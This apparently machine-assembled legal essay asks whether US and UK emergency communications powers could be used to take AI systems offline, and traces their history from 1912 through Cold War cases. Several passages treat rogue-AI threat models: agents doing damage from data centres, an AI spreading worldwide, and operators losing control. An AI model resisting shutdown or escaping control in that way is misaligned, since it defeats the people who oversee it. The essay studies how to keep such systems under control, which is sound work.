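# Wartime and emergency powers to shut down communications in US and UK law, and whether they could take AI systems offline

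## The two laws and what it means to take an AI system offline

Section 706 of the US Communications Act of 1934 and section 132 of the UK Communications Act 2003 give governments emergency powers over communications, including the power to force a telephone company or mobile operator to stop operating. Legislators wrote both sections for networks that carry messages, and neither mentions artificial intelligence. They have drawn new attention because they are already in force, so a government facing a dangerous AI system might be able to use them at once, without waiting for a purpose-built power. The British MP Alex Sobel proposed such a power in 2026, which according to TechRound would cover both data centres and AI systems.

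### Who gives the order, and to whom

Section 706 gives its powers to the President and appears in the US Code as section 606 of title 47, under the heading "War powers of President". (Section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a different law, about the spread of broadband.) Before closing anything, the President must ordinarily issue a proclamation that a war, a threat of war or some other emergency exists, and must also judge the closure necessary for national security or defence. The President may then close radio stations or wire facilities, whoever owns them, and anyone who wilfully disobeys commits a crime. An executive order delegates much of the work to the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but only once the President has made the proclamations and findings that the section requires.

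Under section 132 of the *Communications Act 2003*, a Secretary of State (a senior government minister) can give a direction, which is a binding order, to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom must then give a direction to the company concerned, on terms that Ofcom sets. The minister needs reasonable grounds for believing that this is necessary to protect the public from a threat to public safety or public health, or in the interests of national security. The law guarantees the company a hearing only after the direction has arrived. Section 5 also gives ministers a general power to direct Ofcom on similar grounds, but it expressly bars them from using that power to suspend a provider, so they need section 132 to do that.

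Section 706 is only partly a wartime power, and section 132 is not one at all. The American power to close wire facilities requires a state or threat of war involving the United States, but the power over radio also covers public peril, disaster and other national emergencies. The British section does not mention war and appears in the Act under the heading *Powers to deal with emergencies*. If an AI system caused serious harm in peacetime, with no foreign state behind it, a British minister could act on grounds of public safety alone. A US President could proclaim an emergency and use the radio power, but would have to find a threat of war before using the power over wire facilities.

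### Wire, radio and the companies that carry messages

American law sorts communications by how the signal travels. The US Code defines wire communication as the transmission of writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds by wire, cable or a similar connection, and radio communication as the transmission of the same things by radio. Home broadband lines and undersea cables fall under the first definition, while broadcasting, mobile networks and satellite links fall under the second. Both definitions also cover the facilities, apparatus and services "incidental" to transmission, such as those that receive, forward and deliver messages. A router that passes data along is plainly incidental to transmission, but it is much less clear whether a server that composes an answer is too.

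Most digital traffic uses both radio and cable. A question typed into a phone travels by radio to a mast or Wi-Fi router, then usually by cable the rest of the way. So one exchange with a chatbot can pass through equipment covered by two presidential powers, which can be used under different conditions.

A carrier, or common carrier, is in ordinary terms a business that transmits other people's messages for payment. The US Code makes a related distinction between telecommunications, which moves the user's information without changing its form or content, and an information service, which offers the capability to generate, store, transform or process information. A chatbot looks like an information service under that wording because it produces new text. That classification would not exclude it from section 706, because the section's closure power applies to stations and facilities, while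 the part about giving certain messages priority applies to carriers.

British law covers wire and radio in a single definition. Section 32 of the *Communications Act 2003* defines an electronic communications network as a system for conveying signals by electrical, magnetic or electromagnetic energy, together with the equipment and software the provider uses to do so. The government's Explanatory Notes to the Act give as examples satellite, mobile and cable television networks, and fixed networks such as the internet. An electronic communications service is a service offered over such a network, including internet access. It does not include content services, which involve supplying material for others to transmit or exercising editorial control over it.

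Section 132 also covers an associated facility, which is a facility or service that supports a network or service without being one. The examples in the Explanatory Notes are electronic programme guides and the conditional access systems that control which households can watch a television channel. The statutory definition is much broader and includes anything available for use with a network to make possible, or to support, other services that people receive over it. A data centre might fit that definition, so the term is the most likely basis for arguing that section 132 covers the buildings where AI runs.

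Each country has a communications regulator. According to the US Code, Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate wire and radio communication and to enforce the 1934 Act. The President appoints its five commissioners with the Senate's consent. Section 706 lets the President suspend or amend the FCC's rules, and issue some orders through the FCC, without the Commission's agreement.

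Ofcom has a more central part because of how Britain authorises its networks. Until 2003 a company needed a licence to run a telecommunications system, and running one without a licence was a crime. The 2003 Act replaced licences with an automatic entitlement to provide networks and services, provided that companies notify Ofcom where required and follow its rules, which Ofcom's *General Conditions of Entitlement* (2023) sets out. Under section 132, Ofcom therefore suspends or restricts a provider's "entitlement", meaning its legal right to operate, rather than physically disconnecting its network. A company that carries on regardless commits an offence and faces a fine.

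Section 706 allows the government to interfere with a communications facility in three ways. It can close the facility, which stops it working and may include removing its equipment. It can take the facility over, so that the equipment keeps running but a government department uses or controls it, and the owner is due just compensation. Or it can change the regulations that apply to the facility and leave the owner in charge. The compensation clause mentions use and control but not closure. Section 132 has no equivalent of a takeover. Its suspensions are closest to closure, and its restrictions can be milder, such as an order covering one service out of many. Compensation also differs, since Ofcom may require a suspended provider to compensate its own customers.

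### How a user reaches an AI model

An AI service depends on its model's weights, the billions of numbers of which the model consists. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone who has the weights, and enough computing power, can run a copy. The weights sit on servers in a data centre, a building full of computers that often serves many unrelated businesses. A user's question travels from their device to an internet provider, then across one or more other networks to the cables that enter the data centre. The servers run the question through the weights and send the answer back the same way. Other companies' software can also use the model, through a channel called an application programming interface (API).

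In this arrangement the weights stay on the operator's servers, so cutting the connection between server and user ends the service without destroying anything, and the operator can restore it later. But if a developer has published a model's weights, or a thief has copied them, people can run the model on their own machines, and there is no single connection to cut.

Many current systems also work as agents, meaning that they carry out tasks and send their own requests to websites and other computers. If an agent is doing damage, the traffic leaving the data centre matters more than the traffic coming in, so blocking public access to the service may do nothing to stop it.

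The size of the strongest AI systems also makes them hard to take offline. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but these systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". Those computers may be in different countries. A-Team Insight notes that, for businesses that depend on AI, a domestic shutdown order may affect one part of the chain while the model or its backup is elsewhere.

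### Four points at which an order could bite

An order could take an AI system offline at the model itself, at the data centre's connections, at the internet providers that serve users, or across a whole network.

Stopping the model from running is the most precise of these, and in June 2026 the US government showed that something close to it could happen within hours. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals anywhere. Rozenshtein explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that its other models stayed available. The government relied on export control law, not a communications statute.

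Stopping a model cuts off all its legitimate users along with the dangerous ones. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the public lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days, and that the shutdown came while customers around the world were deploying the models. One of them, Legion LegalTech, sued and told the court that the loss of access was eroding its viability as a business. The episode is only a partial guide to an emergency, because Anthropic complied the same day despite disagreeing with the order, and the models did not resist. Such an order would be much less effective against an operator who refuses to comply or has lost control of the system.

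The owner of a data centre, or the network companies whose cables run into it, can cut its links without the AI company's cooperation. The model may keep running inside, but it can no longer communicate with anyone outside. Everyone else who uses the building would lose their connections too. A former Department of Homeland Security official, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats*, asked whether an outage would "ruin the day" for banks, pipelines, hospitals, manufacturers or the defence industry. That depends on the building, so before giving the order officials would need to know which services rely on it and whether a second copy of the model was running in another data centre.

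Internet providers can block an AI service by refusing to pass traffic to and from the addresses it uses, while its servers stay running and connected. The providers' own customers lose the service, but people in other countries keep it, and determined users at home can often get around the block by routing their traffic through a foreign computer. Blocking also cuts off unrelated websites that share those addresses, which is a real risk because so many services rent space from the same few cloud companies. It suits cases where the danger is what people obtain from a model, but does little against an agent already working on machines elsewhere.

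Shutting down a whole network is the bluntest measure. A sheet on the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* from US Representative Eshoo's office argues that nobody can switch off the internet as such, because it is decentralised. According to the sheet, however, an order under section 706 could require internet providers to cease operations indefinitely, which would have much the same effect for Americans. The Independent reported in 2011 that UK ministers could suspend internet services by ordering providers to shut down or by closing internet exchanges, where separate networks hand traffic to one another. Egypt's government did something similar that January, and according to Silicon UK the blackout paralysed 91 per cent of the country's networks for five days.

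A shutdown on that scale cuts off everyone's calls, payments and news, as well as the communications that emergency responders use to work together. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, still examines a global internet shutdown as one of three last resorts against an AI that had spread around the world. The other two are a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which destroys electronics, and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system.

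An order that takes effect further from the model depends less on the AI company and harms more bystanders. Legislators designed sections 706 and 132 for orders that act on networks, far from the model. The June 2026 order took effect at or near the model and came from a different body of law.

How useful the two sections would be against an AI system depends on when a government may use them, whether they have been tested, and whether they cover the system itself or only the wires, masts and providers that connect it to the world. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) argues that the 1934 Act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in any way that would constrain a President, and the British test depends on what a minister reasonably believes. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania calls section 706 "little used and largely forgotten",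 and Jessica Rosenworcel, speaking as an FCC commissioner in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*, said that it had not been directly applied to the internet.

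## Wartime control of American communications and the first court cases, 1912 to 1959

The American power to close a communications facility began as a condition in radio licences. Under the Radio Act of 1912, a licence let the President close or seize the station "in time of war or public peril or disaster", as quoted in Matthew Conaty's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934* (Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, 2025). Unlike section 706 today, the condition did not require a proclamation, and it did not cover a mere threat of war.

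The legal scholar David Opderbeck traces section 706 back to the 1912 Act in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?* He writes that President Woodrow Wilson used the Act during the First World War to put all radio stations under the Navy. Telephone and telegraph companies held no licences under the Act, so Wilson needed a new law to take over their lines.

### The takeover of 1918

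In a joint resolution of 16 July 1918, Congress let the President supervise, take possession of, control and operate any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system "whenever he shall deem it necessary for the national security or defense". The resolution did not mention closing these systems. The power would lapse when he proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of the peace treaty. The President also set the owners' compensation, and an owner who thought the sum too low could take 75 per cent of it and sue for more, a formula that Congress later reused in section 706.

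Within a week, on 22 July 1918, Wilson issued a proclamation taking over every telephone and telegraph system in the country from midnight on 31 July and putting the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, in charge. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce reprinted it in *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941). Little changed in the daily running of the lines. Wilson told the existing owners, managers and employees to carry on under their own company names until Burleson ordered otherwise, and he let the companies keep paying their regular dividends. On 2 November, nine days before the armistice, he issued a second proclamation covering the marine cables of American companies.

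The government wanted these networks to keep working, and nobody lost telephone or cable service. The lawsuits that followed were therefore about who controlled the lines and who set the prices.

### Who set the price of a local call

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. State of South Dakota* (1919) began as a dispute over telephone rates. In October 1918 Burleson had agreed to contracts under which the government paid the companies fixed sums and kept the earnings. He then set rates to take effect in January 1919. South Dakota's regulators had set lower rates for calls within the state, and the state sued Dakota Central and other companies to stop them from charging Burleson's rates.

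South Dakota's highest court ruled for the state. It assumed that the takeover was lawful, but Congress's resolution let the states keep their "lawful police regulations", and the court read that phrase as including the power to set local rates. When the case reached the US Supreme Court, one lawyer filed a brief on behalf of 37 states.

South Dakota's lawyers also challenged the federal action itself. They argued that raising the price of local calls had nothing to do with winning a war, and that Wilson had treated the war as over in his messages to Congress before Burleson issued his rates.

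Chief Justice Edward White rejected all of this on 2 June 1919. He refused to consider whether conditions in 1918 justified the takeover or whether officials had acted from bad motives. Such a complaint, he wrote, "concerns not a want of power, but a mere excess or abuse of discretion", and judges may not correct a President's discretion. He did consider South Dakota's argument that Wilson had taken more than Congress had given him, but concluded that the resolution authorised complete possession of the lines. He then gave "police regulations" its narrow meaning, covering health, safety and morals, which left control of local rates to the federal government. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented without giving reasons.

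After *Dakota Central*, a company has little hope of persuading a court that an emergency was not serious enough, at least where Congress has left that judgment to the President. It can still argue that the statute does not cover its property or does not permit what the President did to it. White was willing to hear arguments of this kind, which would include an AI developer's claim that its servers are not a "facility or station for wire communication" or a company's claim that it was closed without the proclamation that section 706 requires.

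However, White's treatment of that argument was discouraging for challengers. He supported his reading of the resolution partly with what Wilson, Burleson and Congress had done after it passed, so the government's own conduct became evidence that it had the power.

Congress had declared this war and had limited the resolution to "the present war", so White did not have to decide whether a President could call something else a war. Conaty therefore overstates the ruling when he writes that the U.S. Supreme Court gave the President vast authority to define "war".

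### Cables seized after the fighting stopped

The cable companies had a stronger argument. Burleson took over their lines on 16 November 1918, five days after the armistice, under a proclamation Wilson had signed before it. Commercial Cable and Commercial Pacific Cable sued him in New York, arguing that government control could not improve their service because it was already as fast, full and secret as their cables allowed.

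Learned Hand (1919), then a federal trial judge, dismissed both suits in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Same*, usually cited as *Commercial Cable v. Burleson*, some months before White decided *Dakota Central*. Hand held that a court could not examine whether the seizure was necessary. He admitted that if a court could, he could think of no better allegations to raise the question than the companies' own, and that if those allegations were true, there had been no public necessity for the seizure.

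Hand thought the 1918 resolution was an act of taking private property temporarily for public use. In his view, Congress could give the President property for use in his constitutional duties, just as it could give him money, without asking him to explain when or why he needed it. The resolution made Wilson's own conclusion the only condition. Hand distinguished it from laws in which Congress sets a rule for the public and asks an official to find the facts that bring it into force. Under those laws, a court can check whether the evidence supports the finding. He also argued that a wartime President had to act quickly and "without the trammels of courts or private interests".

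Hand still had to find a constitutional duty that the cables could serve. Commanding the armed forces was the obvious one, since American troops remained in Europe and Russia and needed to communicate. Negotiating the peace was another. The armistice did not end the President's power over the cables, because it only suspended the fighting and Congress had expressly extended the power until a treaty. Hand accepted that the President's decision might be wrong, or might even serve purposes that Congress had not intended, but he thought a judge could not provide the remedy.

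Hand's reasoning has limits that a later challenger could use. He required that the property might be suitable for some presidential duty. The owners also needed an adequate way to obtain compensation, which he found in their right to sue in the Court of Claims. He distinguished older cases in which officers had seized property without statutory authority. In those cases, he said, the emergency had to be real, and a court could review whether it was.

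The U.S. Supreme Court reversed Hand's decision in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson* on 9 June 1919. By then the government had returned the cables and handed over the revenue it had collected, which both sides accepted as enough compensation. The companies feared that the government might seize the cables again or claim the money back, but the justices said that this was not enough to keep the case going. They told Hand to dismiss the suits without prejudice, which left the companies free to sue again if they had new grounds. Conaty quotes Hand's opinion as an example of judicial deference but does not mention the reversal.

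The judge in *United States v. Western*, a dispute over Western Union's plan to land a telegraph cable at Miami Beach, still cited Hand's opinion to show that Congress can leave the decision to seize cables entirely to the President. But in this case the government was relying on the President's own authority in peacetime, and it had not suggested that the landing had a hostile purpose. The judge refused to issue a preliminary injunction against the company. Hand's deference therefore depended on a statute, and a President who wanted to control communications without one had a weaker legal case.

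The end of the cable case shows that a government can stop a challenge to an emergency order by restoring the service and paying the owner, which leaves the courts with nothing to decide. The owner benefits, but the next company to receive such an order has no ruling on whether the order is lawful.

### From the 1934 Act to the Second World War

Congress rewrote the radio power in the Radio Act of 1927. The new version, which Hoover quoted in a presidential document, is close to the modern one. It had the same emergency triggers, along with the need to preserve American neutrality, and it allowed the same three kinds of interference with radio stations. Congress moved this clause into the 1934 Act almost word for word, replacing the old licensing authority with the new FCC. Section 706 was then numbered 606, and orders from the period cite it by that number.

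Some of those involved doubted how far such powers should go in peacetime. At a 1929 hearing, Conaty reports, Senator Clarence Dill said the President had complete power in wartime anyway but was unsure what should happen in peacetime. Major General George Squier of the Army Signal Corps replied that one would have to "weigh very carefully both sides".

In September 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war, President Franklin Roosevelt created the Defense Communications Board through Executive Order 8546. Its members were the chairman of the FCC, the communications chiefs of the Army and the Navy, and senior officials from the State Department and the Treasury. They spent the following months planning how to use the country's communications in a war.

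On 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt issued Executive Order 8964. A library catalogue gives its full title (President of the United States, *Radio stations*, 1941), which covers the "use, control and closing of radio stations" and priority for certain messages. Eight days later the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce reported that Roosevelt had chosen to exercise his radio powers under section 706(c) through the Board.

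Roosevelt could not yet do the same with wires. The 1918 resolution had lapsed, and the committee found that no law gave him power over telephone, telegraph and cable lines. It saw little sense in this gap, because one message might travel partly by radio and partly by wire, and a sender who lost one could often switch to the other. The committee also wanted the President to be able to act without first negotiating contracts, because there were several thousand independent telephone companies, and businesses that were not carriers owned thousands of miles of wire. Because the committee cited those businesses' lines as a reason for the new power, its report supports reading the power to cover more than carriers.

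The committee said that it was not endorsing government ownership and that no agency planned to take over communications in general. Congress added the power over wire communications, now section 706(d), in January 1942.

Roosevelt (1942) invoked section 706(d) on 6 March in *Executive Order 9089*, which authorised the Board to name particular wire facilities, or classes of them, that the Army, the Navy or another agency could use, control, supervise, inspect or close. The order added limits that were not in the statute. Officials could take over or close a facility only if this was essential to national defence and the conduct of the war, and they had to avoid disrupting industry, civilian government and public morale as far as possible. Agencies had to report to the Board what they had done or proposed to do. Owners would keep running their systems unless the Board decided otherwise.

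### Which stations went silent

These orders allowed officials to close stations but do not show that they closed any. The clearest record of a shutdown concerns amateur radio. A bulletin in *Messages copied from W1AW about WWII*, sent to amateur operators on the evening of 10 December 1941, announced that the FCC had ordered all amateur operation in the United States and its territories to stop immediately. If a station was needed for defence, a governor, mayor, police chief or similar official could apply in writing to the Defense Communications Board for an exception.

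This shutdown closed a whole class of station nationwide on the same day as Executive Order 8964, but its legal basis is less clear. According to the bulletin, the FCC withdrew the amateur frequencies from private use because of the declaration of war. The bulletin did not mention section 706. The FCC could have relied on its ordinary control over frequencies, on the President's emergency power or on both. The Board's role links the shutdown to the wartime system but does not quite prove that Roosevelt closed the stations under section 706(c).

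There is less evidence about wire communications. Executive Order 9089 authorised closures but left the Board to choose which facilities to close. The order is good evidence that Roosevelt invoked section 706(d), but it does not show that anyone used that power to shut down a telephone exchange or cut off a cable.

In June 1942, *Executive Order 9183* (Roosevelt, 1942) changed the Board's name to the Board of War Communications. President Harry Truman abolished it in February 1947 and revoked the wartime orders. That July, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, Congress set the 25th as the date on which the declared wars and the national emergencies that Roosevelt had proclaimed in 1939 and 1941 ended for the purposes of section 706. The fighting had ended almost two years earlier.

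### Silencing radio to hide from bombers

American officials next turned to section 706(c) in the early Cold War, when they wanted a way to take radio stations off the air during an attack because bomber crews could find a city by steering towards a station's signal. In October 1951 Congress widened the section to cover other devices whose signals could guide an enemy.

Truman (1951) used the power that December in *Executive Order 10312*, relying on the national emergency he had proclaimed a year earlier, during the Korean War. He delegated his section 706(c) authority to the FCC so that it could prepare plans for private stations and carry them out if an attack came or was imminent. Heads of government departments were to make similar plans for their own transmitters.

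The resulting system was called CONELRAD, short for Control of Electromagnetic Radiation. In an alert, most stations would go off the air, while selected AM stations would carry emergency information on two shared frequencies, 640 and 1240 kilohertz. This would leave enemy navigators few distinctive signals to follow while still keeping the public informed.

Truman kept the delegation narrow. The FCC could not use it to control what stations broadcast, to take them over or to remove their equipment. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the National Security Resources Board had to agree to the FCC's plans, and a silenced station was to resume normal operation as soon as national security allowed. Truman chose these limits, and a later President could drop them. The notes in the U.S. Code show that President Richard Nixon's administration revoked the order in 1969.

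President Dwight Eisenhower delegated more broadly in 1957, in Executive Order 10705, which covered the priority, radio and wire powers together. The order put the Director of the Office of Defense Mobilization in charge. The most intrusive steps, taking over a facility or removing equipment, required the Director to act personally or give express approval in each case.

### Has a President ever invoked section 706?

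Frederick Joyce, a telecommunications lawyer, wrote in JURIST in 2025 that no President had invoked the Communications Act's war powers since Congress passed it in 1934, although earlier in the same article he called them "rarely (if ever) invoked". The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, said in 2024 that no President had invoked section 706(c).

Both statements are wrong. Roosevelt quoted section 706(d) in 1942 and ordered the Board to exercise it, and Truman did the same with section 706(c) and the FCC in 1951. Roosevelt's order of December 1941 is harder to find, but the official notes printed beneath the section list it, and a congressional committee described its effect within days of it. The priority power in section 706(a) also appears to have been used, since the 1941 order covered preference for certain messages too.

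It is more accurate to say that there is no clear case of a President using section 706 to close a named commercial network. The best-documented shutdown came through an FCC order whose basis in section 706 is uncertain, and CONELRAD was a plan for an attack that never happened. Jessica Rosenworcel's statement that nobody had directly applied the section to the internet is consistent with this record.

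In both world wars the government wanted communications for its own use, and in the Cold War it wanted to deny enemy aircraft a signal. None of these orders was also meant to stop a system that was dangerous in itself, which is the purpose now under discussion. They show that a President can set up the administrative arrangements for control in a few days, and that the FCC was able to order thousands of operators off the air in one evening. Those operators were law-abiding licence holders in a country that had just been attacked, so their obedience is weak evidence that a shutdown would work against someone determined to resist.

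### Bendix and what the courts have left undecided

The federal appeals court in Washington decided *Bendix* in November 1959 without ruling on section 706. Conaty counts it among the few cases that directly address section 706(a) and dates it to the Korean War era, although the fighting in Korea had stopped more than six years before the ruling.

The dispute began in April 1958, when the FCC reserved several bands of radio frequencies for the government without public notice. The Office of Defense Mobilization had requested them based on secret evidence about defence needs. Bendix Aviation wanted one of the frequencies to test a device to prevent aircraft collisions. A group of airlines and aviation bodies objected to losing another, for which some carriers had already installed navigation equipment.

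In *Bendix Aviation Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1959), Judge John Danaher ruled for the government. He relied on section 305 of the 1934 Act, under which the President assigns frequencies to the government's own stations, and on the FCC's ordinary power to change its rules. He cited section 706 only in a footnote, as a comparison. He also declined to open the sealed evidence, because he thought the executive's judgment had to prevail whatever the evidence contained. Nobody had to shut down at once, and the airlines could keep using their frequency for the time being if they tolerated interference from government equipment. The FCC also offered them a new frequency.

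Danaher treated the emergency that Truman had proclaimed in 1950 as a continuing concern nine years later, so a proclamation can long outlast the crisis that prompted it. He also showed that the government can move private users off a frequency without using its emergency powers, which may be one reason section 706 has produced so little litigation.

No court has ruled on an order to close anything under section 706. The two cases from 1919 concerned a different law, which let the government take over and operate communications systems, and one of them ended without a binding answer. Judges have also changed how they treat emergency claims since then. Courts have not decided whether a company could challenge a presidential proclamation as false, or whether the phrase "facility or station for wire communication" covers computers that process messages as well as carry them.

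Compensation is also unsettled. Hand upheld the cable seizure only after concluding that the owners could sue for it, but section 706 does not provide compensation for a closure. A company whose facility the President simply closed would probably have to sue under the Constitution's protection of private property, and no court has said whether it would win.

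## What section 706 has said since 1951

No court has ruled on a closure under section 706, so the section's meaning depends mostly on its wording. Congress last changed the substance of that wording in October 1951. The U.S. Code's *War powers of President*, as it stood in April 2026, records only one later change, a renumbering in 1984. Parts of the text are outdated. For example, the radio power still extends to the Canal Zone, an American territory in Panama that ceased to exist in 1979.

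Section 706 has eight subsections, (a) to (h). Three of them contain the President's main powers over private communications. Subsection (a) covers the order in which carriers send messages, (c) covers radio, and (d) covers wires.

| | (a) Priority | (c) Radio | (d) Wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A war in which the United States is engaged; no proclamation needed | Proclamation of war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency; or the need to preserve US neutrality | Proclamation of a state or threat of war involving the United States |
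| **President's judgment** | "Finds" it necessary for defence and security | "Deems" it necessary for security or defence | "Deems" it necessary for security and defence |
| **Object** | Carriers subject to the Communications Act | Radio stations, and other devices that emit radio waves | Facilities and stations for wire communication |
| **Permitted action** | Make carriers send essential messages first | Suspend or amend FCC rules; close stations and some devices and remove their equipment; let a government department use or control them | Suspend or amend FCC rules; close facilities and remove their equipment; let a government department use or control them |
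| **Time limit** | The length of the war | None for closures; rule changes last as long as the President sees fit | Six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if both houses of Congress so resolve |

### Priority messages and protected lines

Opderbeck explains that the President can use the priority power in (a) only if the country is engaged in a war and the President finds priority necessary for national defence and security. A threat of war is not enough, though it was under an old railway freight law that Conaty, writing for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, treats as a forerunner of (a).

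Giving some messages priority delays the others on a crowded network, but it does not shut the network down. A carrier that obeys a priority order is exempt from any existing law that would punish it, or make it pay damages, for favouring some customers. Subsections (c) and (d) contain no such exemption. A company that shut down its network on the President's orders might well have a good defence if its customers sued, but that defence would have to come from its contracts or other law.

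Subsection (b) protects communications instead of restricting them. During a war, it is a crime to obstruct interstate or foreign messages by force or threats of force, and the President may use the armed forces to prevent such obstruction. Congress preserved two provisions of the Clayton Act of 1914 that shield trade unions, apparently so that nobody could use the subsection against an ordinary strike.

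### Why wires need a war and radio does not

Government lawyers had noticed the lack of a wire power before the United States entered the Second World War. In the Justice Department's *Presidential Control of Wireless and Cable Information Leaving the United States* (June 1941), Assistant Solicitor General Charles Fahy considered how Roosevelt could stop harmful messages from leaving the country. Roosevelt had proclaimed an unlimited national emergency three weeks earlier, so Fahy thought the president could already use subsection (c) to take over radio stations, or take the milder step of blocking particular messages while leaving a station with its owner.

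Fahy found no similar statute for cables. He believed Roosevelt could control them anyway as commander in chief, but he recommended legislation "to put the matter beyond doubt". Congress passed it in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor.

The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce described the new subsection (d) as giving the President "in substance the same power" over wires in wartime that he already had over radio. The three permitted actions are the same, but the committee left out public peril, disaster, other national emergencies and the protection of neutrality as triggers. It did not explain why. The country was already at war, so a peacetime trigger may have seemed unnecessary.

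The committee was more careful about how long the power would last. In the bill as first introduced, the six-month limit grammatically applied only to changes in FCC rules. The committee moved it to the front of the list so that it also covered closures and takeovers. Nobody has made the same change to subsection (c), where the phrase about time still applies only to the rules and a closure has no stated end.

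Subsections (c) and (d) also still have different triggers. After an earthquake, for example, the President could use (c) to close mobile phone masts across the country, but could not use (d) to close the fibre-optic cables that connect them. Joyce writes in JURIST that any President can invoke the section's powers whenever there is a purported "national emergency", which fairly describes (c) but not (d).

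Cutting off radio alone would still do great damage, since mobile phones, satellite terminals and many home networks depend on it. It would do less to isolate a data center connected by cable.

### The five-mile clause

Devices other than radio stations gave off signals that could guide an enemy, so in 1951 the Defense Department asked for power over them too. Senator Ed Johnson of Colorado introduced a bill to provide it.

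Manufacturers feared that such a power would have no obvious limit. At hearings in February 1951, David Smith of the electronics company Philco proposed on their behalf that the bill cover only devices whose radiation travelled more than half a mile. Broadcasting Telecasting's *Signal Control* (1951) reports that his evidence impressed the senators, who began considering a limit of about five miles.

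Under the final text, the President may close any station for radio communication, "or any device" that can emit radio waves at frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 100 gigahertz, a range that covers almost all everyday radio technology. A condition follows after a comma: "which is suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". The wording leaves some doubt about whether the five-mile condition applies only to devices or also to radio stations.

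A station owner could point to the comma before "which", because courts sometimes read a condition set off by a comma as applying to everything listed before it. On that reading, the President could not close a low-power transmitter that was useless to a distant pilot.

The history makes this reading unlikely. The earlier text, which the House committee reprinted in 1941, let the President close any radio station, with no distance limit. The Defense Department was asking for more power, and nothing in the record suggests that Congress meant to take some away. *Broadcasting Telecasting* also described the distance limit as applying to "electro-magnetic devices" and expected it to have little effect on radio and television signals. The limit therefore probably protects the owners of other equipment but not broadcasters or mobile operators.

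The clause also means that (c) gives the President little power over computers as such. A server gives off faint radio noise, so it is arguably a device "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". But nobody could navigate by it from five miles away, so the President could not close it on that ground. The President's power to let a government department use or control "any such station or device" is most naturally read as having the same limit. The power to suspend or amend rules has no distance limit, but it applies only to FCC rules.

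### "If he deems it necessary"

The section requires only the proclamation and the President's own judgment that closure is necessary. The President does not have to publish evidence, make findings of fact, notify the owner or hold a hearing, and Congress does not have to approve.

Before 1951, a proclamation was enough for the President to use the radio power in (c). Congress then added the words "if he deems it necessary in the interest of national security or defense", so the President must also decide that closure is necessary. The added words give a court little by which to judge that decision.

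The verb "deem" makes the test whether the President thinks closure is necessary, not whether it is. Congress used the same verb in the 1918 resolution, and Hand relied on it when he refused to examine the cable seizures. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned a law that let the director of the CIA dismiss employees whenever he "shall deem" it advisable. The Supreme Court similarly held that judges could not review whether a dismissal met that standard, but that they could still hear the employee's claim that the agency had violated his constitutional rights. A company closed under section 706 could therefore probably bring a free speech claim, even if it could not dispute the military need.

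Subsection (a) uses "finds" instead, which sounds more demanding but may not be. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court considered an immigration law under which the President must find that someone's entry would harm the national interest. The Court called the law deferential in every clause and doubted that the President had to explain the finding in detail.

The President may be able to close a radio station without issuing a proclamation. Subsection (c) applies upon proclamation of an emergency "or in order to preserve the neutrality of the United States", and preserving neutrality can be read as a separate ground that needs no proclamation. In 1951 Justin Miller, the president of the National Association of Broadcasters, asked the senators to make clear that the President must first proclaim a threat to neutrality, and he drafted wording to that effect. Congress kept the old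 wording. A President who wanted to silence stations during a foreign war could therefore argue that no proclamation was necessary, though issuing one would be easy and safer.

### What counts as a war or a threat of war

The Communications Act defines neither term. Conaty adds that the FCC's rules are no help because they define a "wartime emergency" as an event that permits the President to use the war powers in section 706.

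The definition of "war" matters most for (a), which requires the country to be engaged in one. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* notes that Congress last declared war in June 1942, against Romania. It adds that courts have sometimes read "war" in a statute to mean a declared war, and that Congress amended two laws in response. Under that reading of (a), the priority power would have been unavailable during the wars in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan.

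Judges have not been consistent about what counts as a time of war, even in a single conflict. In *United States v. Anderson* (1968), the highest military court held that Vietnam was a "time of war" when it decided how long the military had to prosecute a soldier for unauthorised absence. Two years later, in *United States v. Averette*, the same court threw out the court-martial of a civilian contractor in Vietnam because the law allowed such trials only "in time of war", which it took to mean a declared war. The court chose the narrower meaning when the phrase exposed civilians to military trial. A company challenging an order under (a) would want a court to read "war" just as narrowly.

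This argument would be of little help to a company closed under (d), because a "threat of war" is enough. A threat normally comes before any declaration, so Congress cannot have meant the President to wait for a declaration. No court has decided how serious or how near the threat must be, or whether it must come from a foreign state. The wording gives a challenger some grounds, since the threat must involve the United States and must be a threat of war, not of harm in general. But *Dakota Central* suggests that judges would be reluctant to second-guess a President who had proclaimed such a threat.

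Conaty also points to cyberwarfare, which blurs the difference between attack and defence. A President could more plausibly describe an attack on American power stations as a threat of war if it came from a foreign government than if it came from a criminal gang. Investigators may not know for weeks which was responsible, but the President might issue a closure order on the first day.

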